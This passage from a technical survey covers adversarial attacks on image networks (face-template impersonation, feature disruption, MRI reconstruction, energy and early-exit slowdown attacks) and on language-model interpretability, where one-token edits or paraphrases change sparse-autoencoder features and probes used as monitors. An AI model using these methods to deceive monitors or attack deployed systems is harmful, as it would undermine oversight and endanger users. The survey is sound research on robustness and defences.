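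The match was close enough to change which images a similarity search would return. In 100 pairs of images on CaffeNet, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in 71% of cases and at least two in common in 95%. For GoogLeNet, another image classifier, the figures were 87% and 100%. The altered images also passed two statistical tests of whether their representations were typical of the guide's neighbourhood, while images altered only to change the label fit in less well. A defence that detects unusual activations could therefore miss this attack.

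The triangle inequality explains why downstream systems inherit the problem. If the altered image's representation is within a distance r of the guide's, then for any stored vector v,

|‖h(x + δ) − v‖ − ‖h(g) − v‖| ≤ r

When r is small compared with the gaps between stored vectors, a search engine, face matcher or similarity score based on distance will give almost the same result for the altered image as for the guide.

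The first-order theory does not explain the size of the effect. Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source image and solved the same problem. The FC7 ratio of the resulting images never fell below about 0.8, whereas the full search reached 0.12 at ε = 10. The slopes at the source image are therefore a poor guide to what is possible across the whole budget. The full search recomputes the slopes as it goes, so the network may still be nearly linear over much shorter distances.

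The attack sometimes failed. On some handwritten digits and low-resolution images, the researchers had to raise ε until the guide became visible. The attack also often stopped short of its target at layer FC7 in a network that had been retrained to recognise photographic styles.

### Impersonating a face

A face-recognition system often has to recognise people who were not in the network's training data, so it cannot use the network's labels. Instead, it averages the network's representations of several photographs of each enrolled person and stores the result as a template. It accepts a new photograph if the photograph's representation is close enough to the template.

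Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, attacked systems of this kind built on VGG Face, a network trained on 2,622 people. For a target template t, they followed the gradient of

½ ‖t − h(x)‖₂²

with respect to the pixels. They scaled each step so that the most affected pixel value moved by one brightness step, and stopped when the system accepted the image as the target or after 500 steps.

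Twelve impostors, six of them from outside the dataset, each tried to pass as every other person in it, for a total of about 31,000 attempts against each system. Every attempt succeeded against the systems that compared hidden representations by Euclidean or cosine distance. About 98% succeeded against the network's own classifier, and those attacks needed slightly more visible changes. Rozsa and colleagues conclude that systems using hidden representations are easier to attack than the classifier.

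Part of this difference probably comes from the thresholds, which Rozsa and colleagues set so that the systems would wrongly accept one unaltered impostor in a thousand. At that rate, an ordinary photograph of a stranger would match two or three of the 2,622 templates by chance. But to fool the classifier, the impostor's image has to score higher for the target than for all 2,621 other people. The researchers expect the attack to work at stricter thresholds too, but they leave open whether the changes would remain hard to see. They set no fixed pixel budget and measured visibility only afterwards, so their success rates do not correspond to a particular ε.

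### Damaging several tasks at once

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, did not aim for a particular target. They pushed the representation as far as possible from where it started:

maximise ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖₂ over all δ
subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The search begins with random noise because the distance is zero at the original image, which gives the attacker no direction to follow. The search uses one middle layer of VGG-16 and needs no labels. The researchers then tested the altered images on other networks, including SegNet, which assigns a class to every pixel, and RetinaNet, which draws boxes around objects.

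| Network and task | Measure | No attack | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegNet, segmentation | Pixels labelled correctly | 79.7% | 52.5% | 32.6% |
| RetinaNet, detection | Mean average precision | 53.8% | 22.8% | 5.2% |
| Inception v3, classification | Accuracy | 95.3% | – | 5.1% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 after adversarial training, classification | Accuracy | 96.9% | – | 75.3% |

Networks for different vision tasks often start from the same general image features, which would explain why damage to those features carries over between tasks. Attacks on the label transferred less well to ordinary classifiers. The strongest label attack built on VGG-16 left Inception v3 with 12.9% accuracy. When a basic label attack ran for more steps, the altered images changed the hidden representation less and were less effective against other networks.

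Naseer and colleagues used a large budget of 16 and give no random-noise baseline for segmentation or detection, so random noise of the same size might have caused some of the damage. The attack also depended on the choice of VGG-16, as the researchers report that they could not change Inception and ResNet representations enough for it to work. Adversarially trained networks resisted the attack better, and the accuracy of one such network on CIFAR-10 fell only from 87.6% to 87.0%.

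### Can a representation move while the label stays?

None of these three attacks held the label fixed. In the 100 CaffeNet pairs, the altered image never kept the source's label and was given the guide's label in 95% of cases. The face attacks changed the recognised identity by design, and Naseer and colleagues measured success by the loss of accuracy. The attack on influence functions by Ghorbani and colleagues is better evidence here, because it kept the label and still had to change the hidden representation.

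AlexNet's last hidden layer suggests how much room an attacker would have, since at most 1,000 of its 4,096 independent directions affect the scores. Suppose that the difference between the source's and the guide's representations is spread evenly over all directions. An attacker who removed only the part that does not affect the scores would reduce the distance to

√(1,000 / 4,096) ≈ 0.49

of its original value, with every score unchanged. Training probably concentrates the differences between classes in directions that do affect the scores, so the real ratio would be higher. The pixel budget may also prevent an attacker from reaching that point.

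### Images reconstructed from measurements

Some networks output an image instead of a label. An MRI scanner records some of the frequencies that make up an image of the body, and software reconstructs the image from them. If x is the image and the matrix A describes the scanner, the measurements are y = Ax. There are usually fewer measurements than pixels, so many images are consistent with the same y. The network f takes y and outputs an estimate of x.

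Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, searched for a small change r to the image that would make

‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖

as large as possible. They tested six networks, four for MRI and two for CT. Three of the MRI networks, called AUTOMAP, Deep MRI and MRI-VN, produced severe errors after changes that were barely visible, and a CT network called Med 50 was moderately unstable. For Deep MRI, the largest change produced an image that a clinician would recognise as impossible. The smallest change was more worrying, because it produced false structures that looked plausible.

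The researchers also added visible details, such as playing-card symbols and letters, to see whether the networks would reproduce them. A CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses lost the details completely, and an MRI network called DAGAN blurred them badly. Deep MRI reproduced them well, although its training images contained no such symbols. In a third test, they supplied more measurements than the networks had been trained to use. Of the five networks that could accept the extra measurements, three produced worse images, one stopped improving, and Deep MRI improved.

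Antun and colleagues observe that networks that did very well on tiny changes tended to do badly on added details, and the reverse. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose that a tumour changes the image by a vector r of length 1 but changes the measurements by only 0.01. A method that correctly reconstructs the image both with and without the tumour must turn a measurement change of 0.01 into an image change of 1. An error in the measurements equal to Ar would then add a tumour to a healthy image. In general, a method that recovers a detail r must be able to amplify some measurement changes by at least

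‖r‖ / ‖Ar‖

This applies to every reconstruction method, with or without a neural network. Conventional methods based on compressed sensing avoid the problem by assuming images have a simple mathematical description, which rules out many differences that would barely affect the measurements.

To check that the instability came from the networks, Antun and colleagues gave the same altered inputs to conventional methods, which reconstructed them well. But they had designed those alterations to fool the networks, and a fair comparison would also include alterations designed to fool the conventional methods. *On Instabilities of Conventional Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction to Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) tested conventional methods for scanners with several receiver coils and found large instabilities in them too. This weakens the claim that the instability comes specifically from deep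 learning, though it does not overturn the results for single-coil scanners.

Patient movement and equipment noise cause small errors in scans even without an attacker. But the search finds the worst error, and ordinary noise might rarely come close to it. Antun and colleagues accept that large statistical tests might show that serious errors are infrequent. In reconstruction, the image is the network's prediction and there is no separate label to hold fixed, so these experiments show that the prediction itself is fragile.

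### When running cost depends on the input

A network that performs every multiplication, including multiplications by zero, does almost the same amount of work for every image of a given size. An attacker can increase energy use or delay only if the hardware or the network does less work on some inputs. Energy and delay attacks are therefore usually tailored to particular architectures or hardware, as Brachemi Meftah and colleagues describe.

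*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* recounts the first work on sponge examples, by Shumailov and colleagues in 2020. These inputs raised energy use and delay by a factor of about 30 on language-processing networks, where the attacker can lengthen the sequence to be processed. In a test on a commercial translation service, a single input raised the response time from about one millisecond to several seconds. These effects are much larger than any reported for small changes to images, but lengthening a translation also changes the network's output.

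For image networks on hardware that skips zeros, the cost depends on how many activations are above zero:

N(x) = Σᵢ 1[aᵢ(x) > 0]

Each term is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. The count changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and a gradient-based search has nothing to follow. An attacker can use a smooth stand-in such as

Σᵢ aᵢ² / (aᵢ² + σ)

which approaches the count as σ shrinks towards zero. This solves the same problem that softplus solves for explanations. The stand-in has to be chosen with care. Simply maximising the sum of the activations, for example, could make units that are already active more active without switching on any others.

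*The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) describes a gradient-based attack that increases the density of activations and a genetic algorithm that repeatedly selects and recombines the images in a pool that take the most computation to process. The genetic algorithm needs neither a gradient nor the network's weights. Because its pool starts from random images, it shows that inputs requiring more computation exist, but not that a small change to an ordinary photograph can produce one.

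### Draining a battery without changing the class

Spiking networks make the link between input and energy unusually direct. Their units communicate through all-or-nothing pulses called spikes, and each spike triggers one operation for every outgoing connection. The number of operations is therefore

Σₙ (outgoing connections of unit n) × (spikes from unit n)

On Intel's Loihi 1 chip, each operation uses about 23.6 picojoules.

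*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* attacks three spiking neural networks, which classify handwritten digits, spoken digits and hand gestures. The inputs come from sensors that record only events, so every entry is 0 or 1 and the attacker flips entries instead of adjusting brightness. A separate search for each input raised the number of operations by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 without changing the predicted class for at least 98% of inputs. The extra energy was between 14 microjoules and 13.24 millijoules per input, which the researchers calculated from the operation counts and did not measure on a chip.

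The attacker needs the network's weights and must run a search between the sensor and the network for every input, which may be too slow for a live device. The researchers consider a second attack more realistic. It applies one precomputed pattern of flips to everything the sensor records. A light in a camera's field of view might have a similar effect. The second attack raised the number of operations by a factor of only 1.09 to 1.24. A factor of 1.24 would shorten battery life by about 19% if the network used all of the device's power, and by less if the device also powered a screen or a radio.

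### Stopping a network from finishing early

Some networks have extra classifiers attached to their inner layers. If one of these is confident enough, the network returns that classifier's answer and skips the remaining layers. The amount of computation then depends directly on confidence, and earlier experiments showed that an attacker can lower confidence without changing the label.

Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, attacked several such networks with a budget of 0.03 per pixel. The number of layers a network runs is a whole number and has no useful gradient, so they instead used the gradient of how far each inner classifier's probabilities are from being equal across all classes. Equal probabilities give the lowest possible confidence, so the network keeps running layers.

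A score called efficacy measures the savings. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of inputs finished against the share of the full computation used. This area equals one minus the average share of computation used, so an efficacy of 0.77 means that the network uses 23% of the full computation on average. The table gives results for a network based on VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Efficacy | Average cost | Accuracy |
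|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 23% | 88% |
| Label attack on all classifiers | 0.85 | 15% | 10% |
| Slowdown attack | 0.01 | 99% | 13% |
| Slowdown attack favouring the correct label | 0.02 | 98% | 81% |

The label attack made the network faster because its inner classifiers became confidently wrong. The last attack instead increased computation about fourfold while leaving most answers correct. It aimed for probabilities that were nearly equal but slightly favoured the right class. Given the two accuracy figures, at least 69% of the images must have had the correct label both before and after this attack. Computation and accuracy can therefore change almost independently. The attacker needs to know the correct labels, but someone who only wanted to preserve the network's original answers could use those answers instead. Random noise within the same budget lowered efficacy by at most about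 3%.

An attack can increase delay more than it increases computation. In one test, a small device ran the first part of a network and sent only difficult images to a remote server. On CIFAR-10, the attack raised the share of images sent from 5% to 96% and the average delay from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds. On a harder dataset, the average delay rose from 7.4 to about 11 milliseconds. The paper's headline figure of a 1.5- to 5-fold increase in delay is confusing because it appears to compare the added delay with the 2 milliseconds the attacker spent on each image.

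The attack was weaker when the attacker didn't have the target network's weights. Images altered to slow a different kind of early-exit network reduced the VGG-16 network's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.63, while images altered to slow the VGG-16 network had almost no effect on the other network. Applying the same change to every image reduced the VGG-16 network's efficacy to 0.62.

Adversarial training on label attacks protected labels much better than efficiency. After this training, the slowdown attack lowered the VGG-16 network's accuracy only from 72% to 70%, but raised its average computation from 39% of the full amount to 67%. Training on slowdown examples instead reduced average computation to 26% normally and 56% under attack. However, the label attack on all classifiers then reduced accuracy to 14%, compared with 23% after training on ordinary label attacks. Training on both kinds of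 example returned average computation to 39% normally and 67% under attack.

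## Tests on the internal features of language models

Attacks on hidden representations matter more when people read them directly, as they often do with language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers in this field often translate activations into labelled features. Such a feature is a reliable guide to meaning only if it stays active when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning.

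### How activations become labelled features

A language model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block adds its results to the vectors instead of replacing them, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. If H holds the residual-stream vectors of all the tokens, one block computes

H′ = H + Attention(H)
H_next = H′ + MLP(H′)

The attention step moves information between tokens. The MLP, a small feedforward network, then processes each token's vector separately.

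A sparse autoencoder takes as input the vector h for one token at one layer. It computes W h + b, which contains a score for each feature, and applies an activation function φ, such as ReLU, to the scores.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, test a sparse autoencoder that rewrites 768 activations from GPT-2, a small language model, as 24,576 features. The autoencoder's activation function, φ, determines which features count as active. ReLU keeps every positive score, JumpReLU sets a score to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, and TopK keeps only the K highest scores.

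JumpReLU and TopK can turn a small change in a score into a large change in a feature. Suppose a TopK autoencoder keeps the two highest scores, and three features have scores of 5.00, 3.01 and 3.00. The autoencoder outputs (5.00, 3.01, 0). If the third score rises by 0.02, the output becomes (5.00, 0, 3.02), and the second feature drops to zero although its score has not changed.

A transcoder has the same structure but a different job. It reads the vector h′ that enters the MLP and tries to reproduce the MLP's output:

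z = φ(W h′ + b),  W′ z + b′ ≈ MLP(h′)

The autoencoder's features describe what the residual stream contains at one point, and the transcoder's features describe what the MLP computes there. Both networks only approximate the language model's activations, and the model doesn't use either of them to produce its answer.

To label a feature, researchers usually give another language model the passages that activate it and ask for a short description. The description may fit those passages well but also fit others that don't activate the feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests for this by having a language model write new texts similar to 15 activating examples, then counting how many activate the feature. Some features with a clear meaning activated on few of the new texts. Someone who concludes that a topic is absent because such a feature is inactive will often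 be wrong, even when no attacker has changed the text.

### Text has no natural ε

Text can't be changed as slightly as an image, where a pixel can shift by 1/255 of the brightness range. The smallest possible replacement swaps one token for another, which alters a tenth of a ten-token headline. A researcher could measure the distance between the two tokens' vectors inside the model, but almost every point between those vectors corresponds to no token.

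Because text is made of discrete tokens, a defender could in principle use a computer to check every version of a short sentence that differs from it by one replaced token. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a ten-token sentence has about 1.28 million such versions. With two replacements, the number rises to about 740 billion.

The number of edits does not measure how much the meaning changes, though. Li and colleagues assume that the distance in meaning between two texts is between L₁ and L₂ times the number of token edits, where L₁ and L₂ are positive constants that they do not estimate. The lower limit implies that every edit changes the meaning, even replacing a word with a perfect synonym, so under this assumption some change in the features is always correct. A test could instead allow only rewordings that preserve the meaning, but then someone has to judge whether they do.

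### Changing one token

Li and colleagues tested Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, whose autoencoders use JumpReLU, and Llama 3 8B, whose autoencoder uses TopK. The texts came from four collections: harmful and harmless requests, news headlines, film reviews, and sentences about the arts and sciences. For each combination they chose 200 pairs of unrelated texts. After each text they added a short prompt asking for a summary, and they read the features at the last token.

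Their four scenarios combine two choices. An attack can either push the features away from those of the original text or pull them towards those of the unrelated text in the pair. It can also aim at the most active features as a group or at one chosen feature. For the group, they measured

overlap = (features among the k most active for both texts) / k

where k is the number of features that the unrelated text activates. For a single feature, an attack succeeded if it switched the feature on or off as intended.

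Each attack could replace or append only one token. Attacks that pushed the features away from those of the original text left an overlap of roughly 20% to 30%. The researchers had selected unrelated pairs of texts with an initial overlap below 30%, or 35% for the smaller Gemma model, so the altered text shared about as few features with its original as with a text on another subject. Attacks that pulled the features towards those of the unrelated text nearly doubled the overlap with it. These figures are averages over every position in the text, so an attacker who picked the best position would have a larger effect.

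Attacks on single features succeeded for over 60% of the chosen features, and for about 90% when the aim was to switch a feature off. But attempts to switch on the features with the lowest activation for the original text consistently failed. Li and colleagues suspect that many of these features do not activate on any input. The group attacks also worked, though less well, on models other than the one used to design them.

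The baseline for ordinary edits, comparable to random noise on an image, was replacing single words with synonyms. Fifty such replacements per text left an average overlap of 66% to 73%, depending on the model and autoencoder, and never switched a chosen feature on or off. The chosen features had the highest or lowest activation, which a mild edit is least likely to flip, so the result does not show that features with moderate activation are stable.

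Li and colleagues conclude that the attacks manipulate the interpretation without notably affecting the model's own activations. To check this, they trained probes on the residual stream to detect a broad property of each text, such as whether a headline was about business. After the attacks, the share of texts in which a probe missed the property rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points.

This is good evidence that the broad property remained readable, but it does not show that the activations stayed the same. An autoencoder's only input is h, so its features can change only if h does. Each probe measures movement along a single direction, so it can give the same yes-or-no answer even after h changes a lot in other directions.

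Some of the new features may also have been correct. In one example, replacing "sales" with "defenses" in a headline about falling sales raised its overlap with a sports headline from 27% to 61%. "Defenses" often appears in sports reports, so a feature related to sport might reasonably become active. Other replacements inserted fragments of computer code into ordinary sentences, which a reader would notice immediately.

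### Rewording a sentence

Ladner and Althoff limited the changes to rewordings and tested five model families. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia and chose the content word with the most dictionary senses in each as the target. At the mildest level, they replaced one content word before the target with a synonym from WordNet, a lexical database. At the next level, they replaced all the content words before the target. At the strongest level, a language model rephrased the sentence but kept the target.

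They compared the 20 most active features at the target word before and after, using the Jaccard index:

J = (number of features in both sets) / (number of features in either set)

If two sets of 20 features share 10, they contain 30 different features, so the index J is 10/30, or 0.33. J is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. The table gives the average over each model's layers.

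| Model | Network | One synonym | All content words | Full paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
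| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

After one word was swapped for a synonym, the GPT-2 autoencoder kept about 11 of its top 20 features and the Gemma 2 autoencoder kept 17 or 18. After a full paraphrase, they kept about 5 and 14, respectively. The transcoder was much more stable than the autoencoder on GPT-2 but much less stable on Gemma 2. The falls of 73% and 95% highlighted in the paper's text are for the worst layer of the GPT-2 autoencoder, the least stable network in the study. In the worst layer of the Gemma 2 autoencoder, the falls were 38% and 67%.

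These figures are based on the lowest overlap found in a search, not on an average over reworded sentences. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff ran the rewordings through the model and recorded the range of each activation at the target word. These ranges form a box in the space of activations, which Ladner and Althoff searched for the point with the lowest overlap. Most points in the box do not correspond to any sentence.

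An attacker has much more freedom in this search than when rewording text. In GPT-2, the attacker can set each of 768 activations to whichever end of its range helps the attack, just as an attacker on an image chooses a sign for every pixel. A rewording might also move every activation to an end of its range, but in a direction unrelated to a feature's weights. By the arithmetic used earlier for pixels, the search could then move that feature's score about 0.8 × √768 ≈ 22 times as far as the rewording typically would. Real rewordings would therefore normally preserve more features than the table suggests.

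The same problem affects the paper's opening example, in which a synonym removes the biological features from a sentence about culturing a laboratory sample. The appendix gives "someone" and "somebody" as a permitted exchange, but the researchers obtained the changed features by searching the box for a point that suppressed four biological features of the original. Three of the eight strongest features remained, giving a Jaccard index of 0.23. The researchers write that nothing in the model changed, which is true of its weights, but the search changed the activations that the autoencoder read.

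### Features lost in real paraphrases

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used real paraphrases instead of an attack. They trained TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured the probability that a feature active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase, which they call the feature's sensitivity. They sorted the features by how often they were active.

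In an autoencoder with 12,288 features and K = 128, common features had a sensitivity of 0.96 and rare ones 0.58. On a larger second set of paraphrases, rare features had a sensitivity of 0.47. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because "common" features are active on at least half of all inputs and would be active on most paraphrases even if they did not depend on their meaning. Rare features are active on only 0.5% to 5% of inputs, so a sensitivity of about 0.5 is far above chance.

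The TopK cutoff explains many of the losses. Huang and colleagues grouped the active features by how far their scores were above the cutoff. After a paraphrase, 94.1% of the features in the closest group dropped out, compared with 0.6% in the farthest group. One rare feature ranked 128th, the last rank kept, and its score was only 0.022 above the cutoff. After the paraphrase it ranked 155th and dropped out. The hidden representation may still contain the text's meaning when this happens.

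Raising K lets more features through, but it reduced average sensitivity for rare features from 0.645 at K = 32 to 0.497 at K = 128, because the additional places go to features with similar scores that easily change order. The number of features in the autoencoder made little difference. The autoencoder also reconstructed the hidden representation more accurately as K rose, so a developer who judged it by reconstruction alone would choose the less stable setting.

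The problem varies greatly between models. Under the same procedure, rare features had a sensitivity of 0.93 to 0.99 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and about 0.65 to 0.67 in Gemma 2 9B. A training method that keeps active features ranked above competing features on paraphrases raised GPT-2's figure on the larger set from 0.47 to 0.56 but did not improve Gemma's. Huang and colleagues averaged activations over all tokens in a text before comparing them, so these figures do not measure how stable a feature is at a single word.

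Some features can remain reliable enough for research after texts are paraphrased, but not reliable enough for judging a single text. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) selected one feature for each of five personality traits and checked them on 500 fully paraphrased pairs of texts per trait. All five still met the selection thresholds, but the feature for openness was active on only 208 of the 500 texts that expressed the trait and on 113 of the 500 that expressed its opposite.

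Other researchers already assume that features stay stable when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) uses autoencoder features to measure whether a paraphrase has kept the meaning of a text. If features also respond to wording, a low score may mean only that the words have changed.

### Did the model itself change?

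Ladner and Althoff report that GPT-2's most likely next token changed in 21% of single-word replacements. The model responded differently in those cases, so finding different features may have been correct. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge this and attribute part of the instability to the model. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), paraphrasing science questions also lowered the accuracy of two larger models, each with 7 billion parameters, by 6 to 10 percentage points. Some wrong answers became right, so the share of answers that changed was larger than the fall in accuracy.

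The most likely token changed in 21% of cases, but this figure is a crude measure of how much the model's output changed. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.101 and 0.100, a trivial change can reverse their order. In the other 79% of cases, the most likely token stayed the same, but its probability could have changed a great deal, just as an image classifier's confidence can change while its label stays the same. Ladner and Althoff do not report the feature overlap separately for those cases.

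The image experiments provide much stronger evidence on this point, because Dombrowski and colleagues changed explanations while keeping the outputs almost fixed. Neither of the searches on language-model features held the outputs fixed, so they show that features are sensitive to input changes, but not that features can change while the model's answer stays the same.

A cleaner test would start with real rewordings that people had judged to have the same meaning. It would keep only those that barely changed the probabilities of all possible next tokens, then compare the features at the activations that these sentences actually produced. One token is a small part of an answer, so the test should also compare full responses. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) offers a suitable measure for k rewordings of one prompt:

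consistency = (number of rewordings that produce the most common answer) / k

In this test, the model always picks its most likely next token, so random sampling can't cause any of the differences. If eight of ten rewordings produce the same answer, consistency is 0.8, and a researcher could compare the features across those eight rewordings.

The test would also need two baselines. One is the overlap between unrelated sentences, because features active on most inputs make any two sentences look partly alike. The other is the overlap after moving h in a random direction by the same distance that the rewording moved it. If rewording removed more features than the random movement did, distance alone could not explain the loss.

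If rewording an input deactivated many features without changing the output, the autoencoder might be representing the model's activations inaccurately, or the model might reach the same answer in different ways for the two wordings. A researcher could tell these apart by removing a feature's contribution from h and checking whether the answer changes. If the answer depends on that contribution under both wordings but the feature is active under only one, the autoencoder has failed to detect the feature under the other.

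### Are probes more stable?

A linear probe computes w·h + b and compares the result with a threshold. Features don't compete in a probe, so its reading can't disappear just because another feature became stronger. Li and colleagues trained probes whose outputs barely changed under edits that replaced most of the top features. This result favours the probes, but the attacks targeted the features, and an attack designed for the probes might have worked on them too.

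A probe can also learn the wording of its training examples. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested probes that separate true statements from false ones and found that the probes became less accurate when the statements were presented in superficially different ways. This held across several probing methods, model families and datasets, even when the model usually answered correctly on a standard test.

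Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, reports a larger drop. Zolfaghari trained two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers, and used probes to tell their activations apart. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random example from one version above a random example from the other. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions but near 0.5, the level of guessing, on paraphrases.

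This result is hard to interpret. For four of the five models, probes trained on the original questions worked almost as well on exam questions from a different dataset, which ought to be a bigger change than a paraphrase. The probes also distinguish two versions of a model rather than true answers from false ones, and Zolfaghari found that this kind of training leaves a strong trace in the activations regardless of the answers' content.

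Milder changes have smaller effects. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) placed phrases such as "Simply put" before correct and incorrect answers and found that correctness accounted for about 17 times as much variation in the directions used by the probe as phrasing did. The probe's performance fell by 7.2%. These phrases leave the answer intact, so the test is much easier than a real paraphrase. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026), translating a query into Spanish or Italian lowered a probe's score by an average of 12.5 points on Gemma 2. On Llama 3.1, only Italian lowered it, by 6.7 points.

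### Probes on new kinds of data

Ordinary changes in the data can matter as much as rewording. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a probe trained on MATH, a collection of competition problems, scored an AUROC of only 0.63 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, even though the language model was the same. Describing each activation by its relation to a fixed set of reference examples raised the score to 0.75, so the activations contained usable information that the standard probe had missed.

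*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) gives another reason not to conclude too quickly that a representation has lost information when a probe's accuracy drops. Probes on networks with random weights were 20.6% to 28.9% accurate on new text with numbered sentences, and 11.1% to 12.2% on the same text without the numbers. Removing the numbers also shortened the text and moved every later token, which may have been enough to lower the probe's accuracy. A new probe trained on the unnumbered text might still have found the information.

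The new data may also contain less information. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which uses an artificial statistical task, the share of variation that a probe could explain fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed. The model's prediction error rose 12- to 15-fold, but even an ideal predictor's error would have risen roughly five- to sevenfold. A researcher needs to know how well the best possible method could do on the new data before blaming the probe or the model.

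Several probes have kept working when their inputs changed. *Legible Failures* (2026) trained probes to detect when a model had confused which facts belonged to which entity. Without retraining, the probes still detected this confusion better than the model's own confidence did on six models when the test used new vocabulary, new distracting text or a different amount of competing information. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), probes that predict whether generated code is correct also stayed well above chance on a different benchmark.

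The shifts in these two studies stayed within one type of task. Deployed systems face larger shifts, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

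## Robust training, smoothing and formal verification

The best-known defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked versions of its training images. The training procedure solves

minimise over the weights: average over examples of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y) ]

For each image x with correct label y, an inner step searches for the input change that raises the loss most. An outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that point. The objective includes only the loss on the label, so any protection for explanations, hidden representations or the computation needed to run the network is a side effect.

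### What a stable label requires

Let m(x) be the lead of the top score over the runner-up. For small changes, the label is safe if

m(x) > ε ‖∇m‖₁

so a network can protect its label with a large lead, a small gradient or both. A gradient map needs something different. The change in the gradient is approximately Hδ, where H is the Hessian, so the map is stable only if Hδ is small compared with the gradient for every permitted δ.

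A stable label does not guarantee a stable attribution map, nor does a stable map guarantee a stable label. Suppose one class has the score 10 + max(x₁, x₂) and the other always scores 0. At (1.01, 1.00) the first class leads by 11.01, so changes of 0.01 can't come close to reversing the label, but they can reverse the attribution map from (1, 0) to (0, 1). If the lead is instead 100(x₁ − x₂), the attribution map is (0.5, 0.5) at every input, but at (1.001, 1.000) a change of 0.01 can reverse the label.

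Confidence is more closely linked to adversarial training, because the usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class. If the worst loss within the budget is ℓ, p never falls below e^(−ℓ). For example, a worst loss of 0.2 keeps p at about 0.82 or higher. This protects correct predictions from attacks that lower confidence, at least on the training images and if the inner search found the worst change. It does not limit confidence in a wrong answer on a new image.

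Running cost has no such link, which may be why Hong and colleagues found that adversarial training protected labels much better than efficiency.

Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose training on rules that connect internal concepts to labels, such as "anything red and octagonal is a stop sign". Probes on the hidden layers give each concept a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and a differentiable form of logic combines these values. In one standard version of this logic, the truth of "a implies b" is 1 − a(1 − b). If the probes give "red and octagonal" a value of 0.9 and the network gives "stop sign" 0.2, the rule has a truth value of 0.28. An attacker can use the gradient of this value to find input changes that lower it, and the developer can retrain on the changed inputs.

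An attack can break the rule "not octagonal implies not a stop sign" by switching off the octagon probe while leaving the label "stop sign" unchanged. Ordinary adversarial training doesn't target that failure because the label stays the same. Dankworth and Schwalbe present the benefits as hypotheses and report no experiments. They also expect the concepts to be easier to attack than the logic, so retraining may mostly correct errors in the probes.

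### Does adversarial training protect confidence?

Galil and El-Yaniv concluded that standard adversarial training gives no significant protection against their attack on confidence rankings. They compared an ordinary EfficientNetB0 with one trained with AdvProp, a form of adversarial training. The table gives the area under the risk–coverage curve, multiplied by 1,000, where a larger area means a worse ranking.

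| Attack | Ordinary training | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1 | 73.4 |
| Black-box, ε = 0.005 | 185.1 | 127.3 |
| Black-box, ε = 0.05 | 300.9 | 295.5 |
| White-box, ε = 0.0005 | 291.5 | 144.7 |
| White-box, ε = 0.005 | 553.3 | 569.9 |

Their conclusion fits the largest budgets, where the two networks did about equally badly. With 76.56% accuracy, the worst possible area for the AdvProp network is about 574, and the strongest attack came close to that by reversing the network's ranking almost completely. At smaller budgets AdvProp helped considerably. The white-box attack with ε = 0.0005 raised the area by 71, compared with 222 for the other network, and the black-box attack with ε = 0.005 raised it by 54, compared with 116.

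The evidence also comes from a single adversarially trained network, and Galil and El-Yaniv do not report how often attacks change its labels. They suspect that ordinary adversarial training focuses on large changes that cross a class boundary, and suggest training on smaller changes or on inputs altered by their attack.

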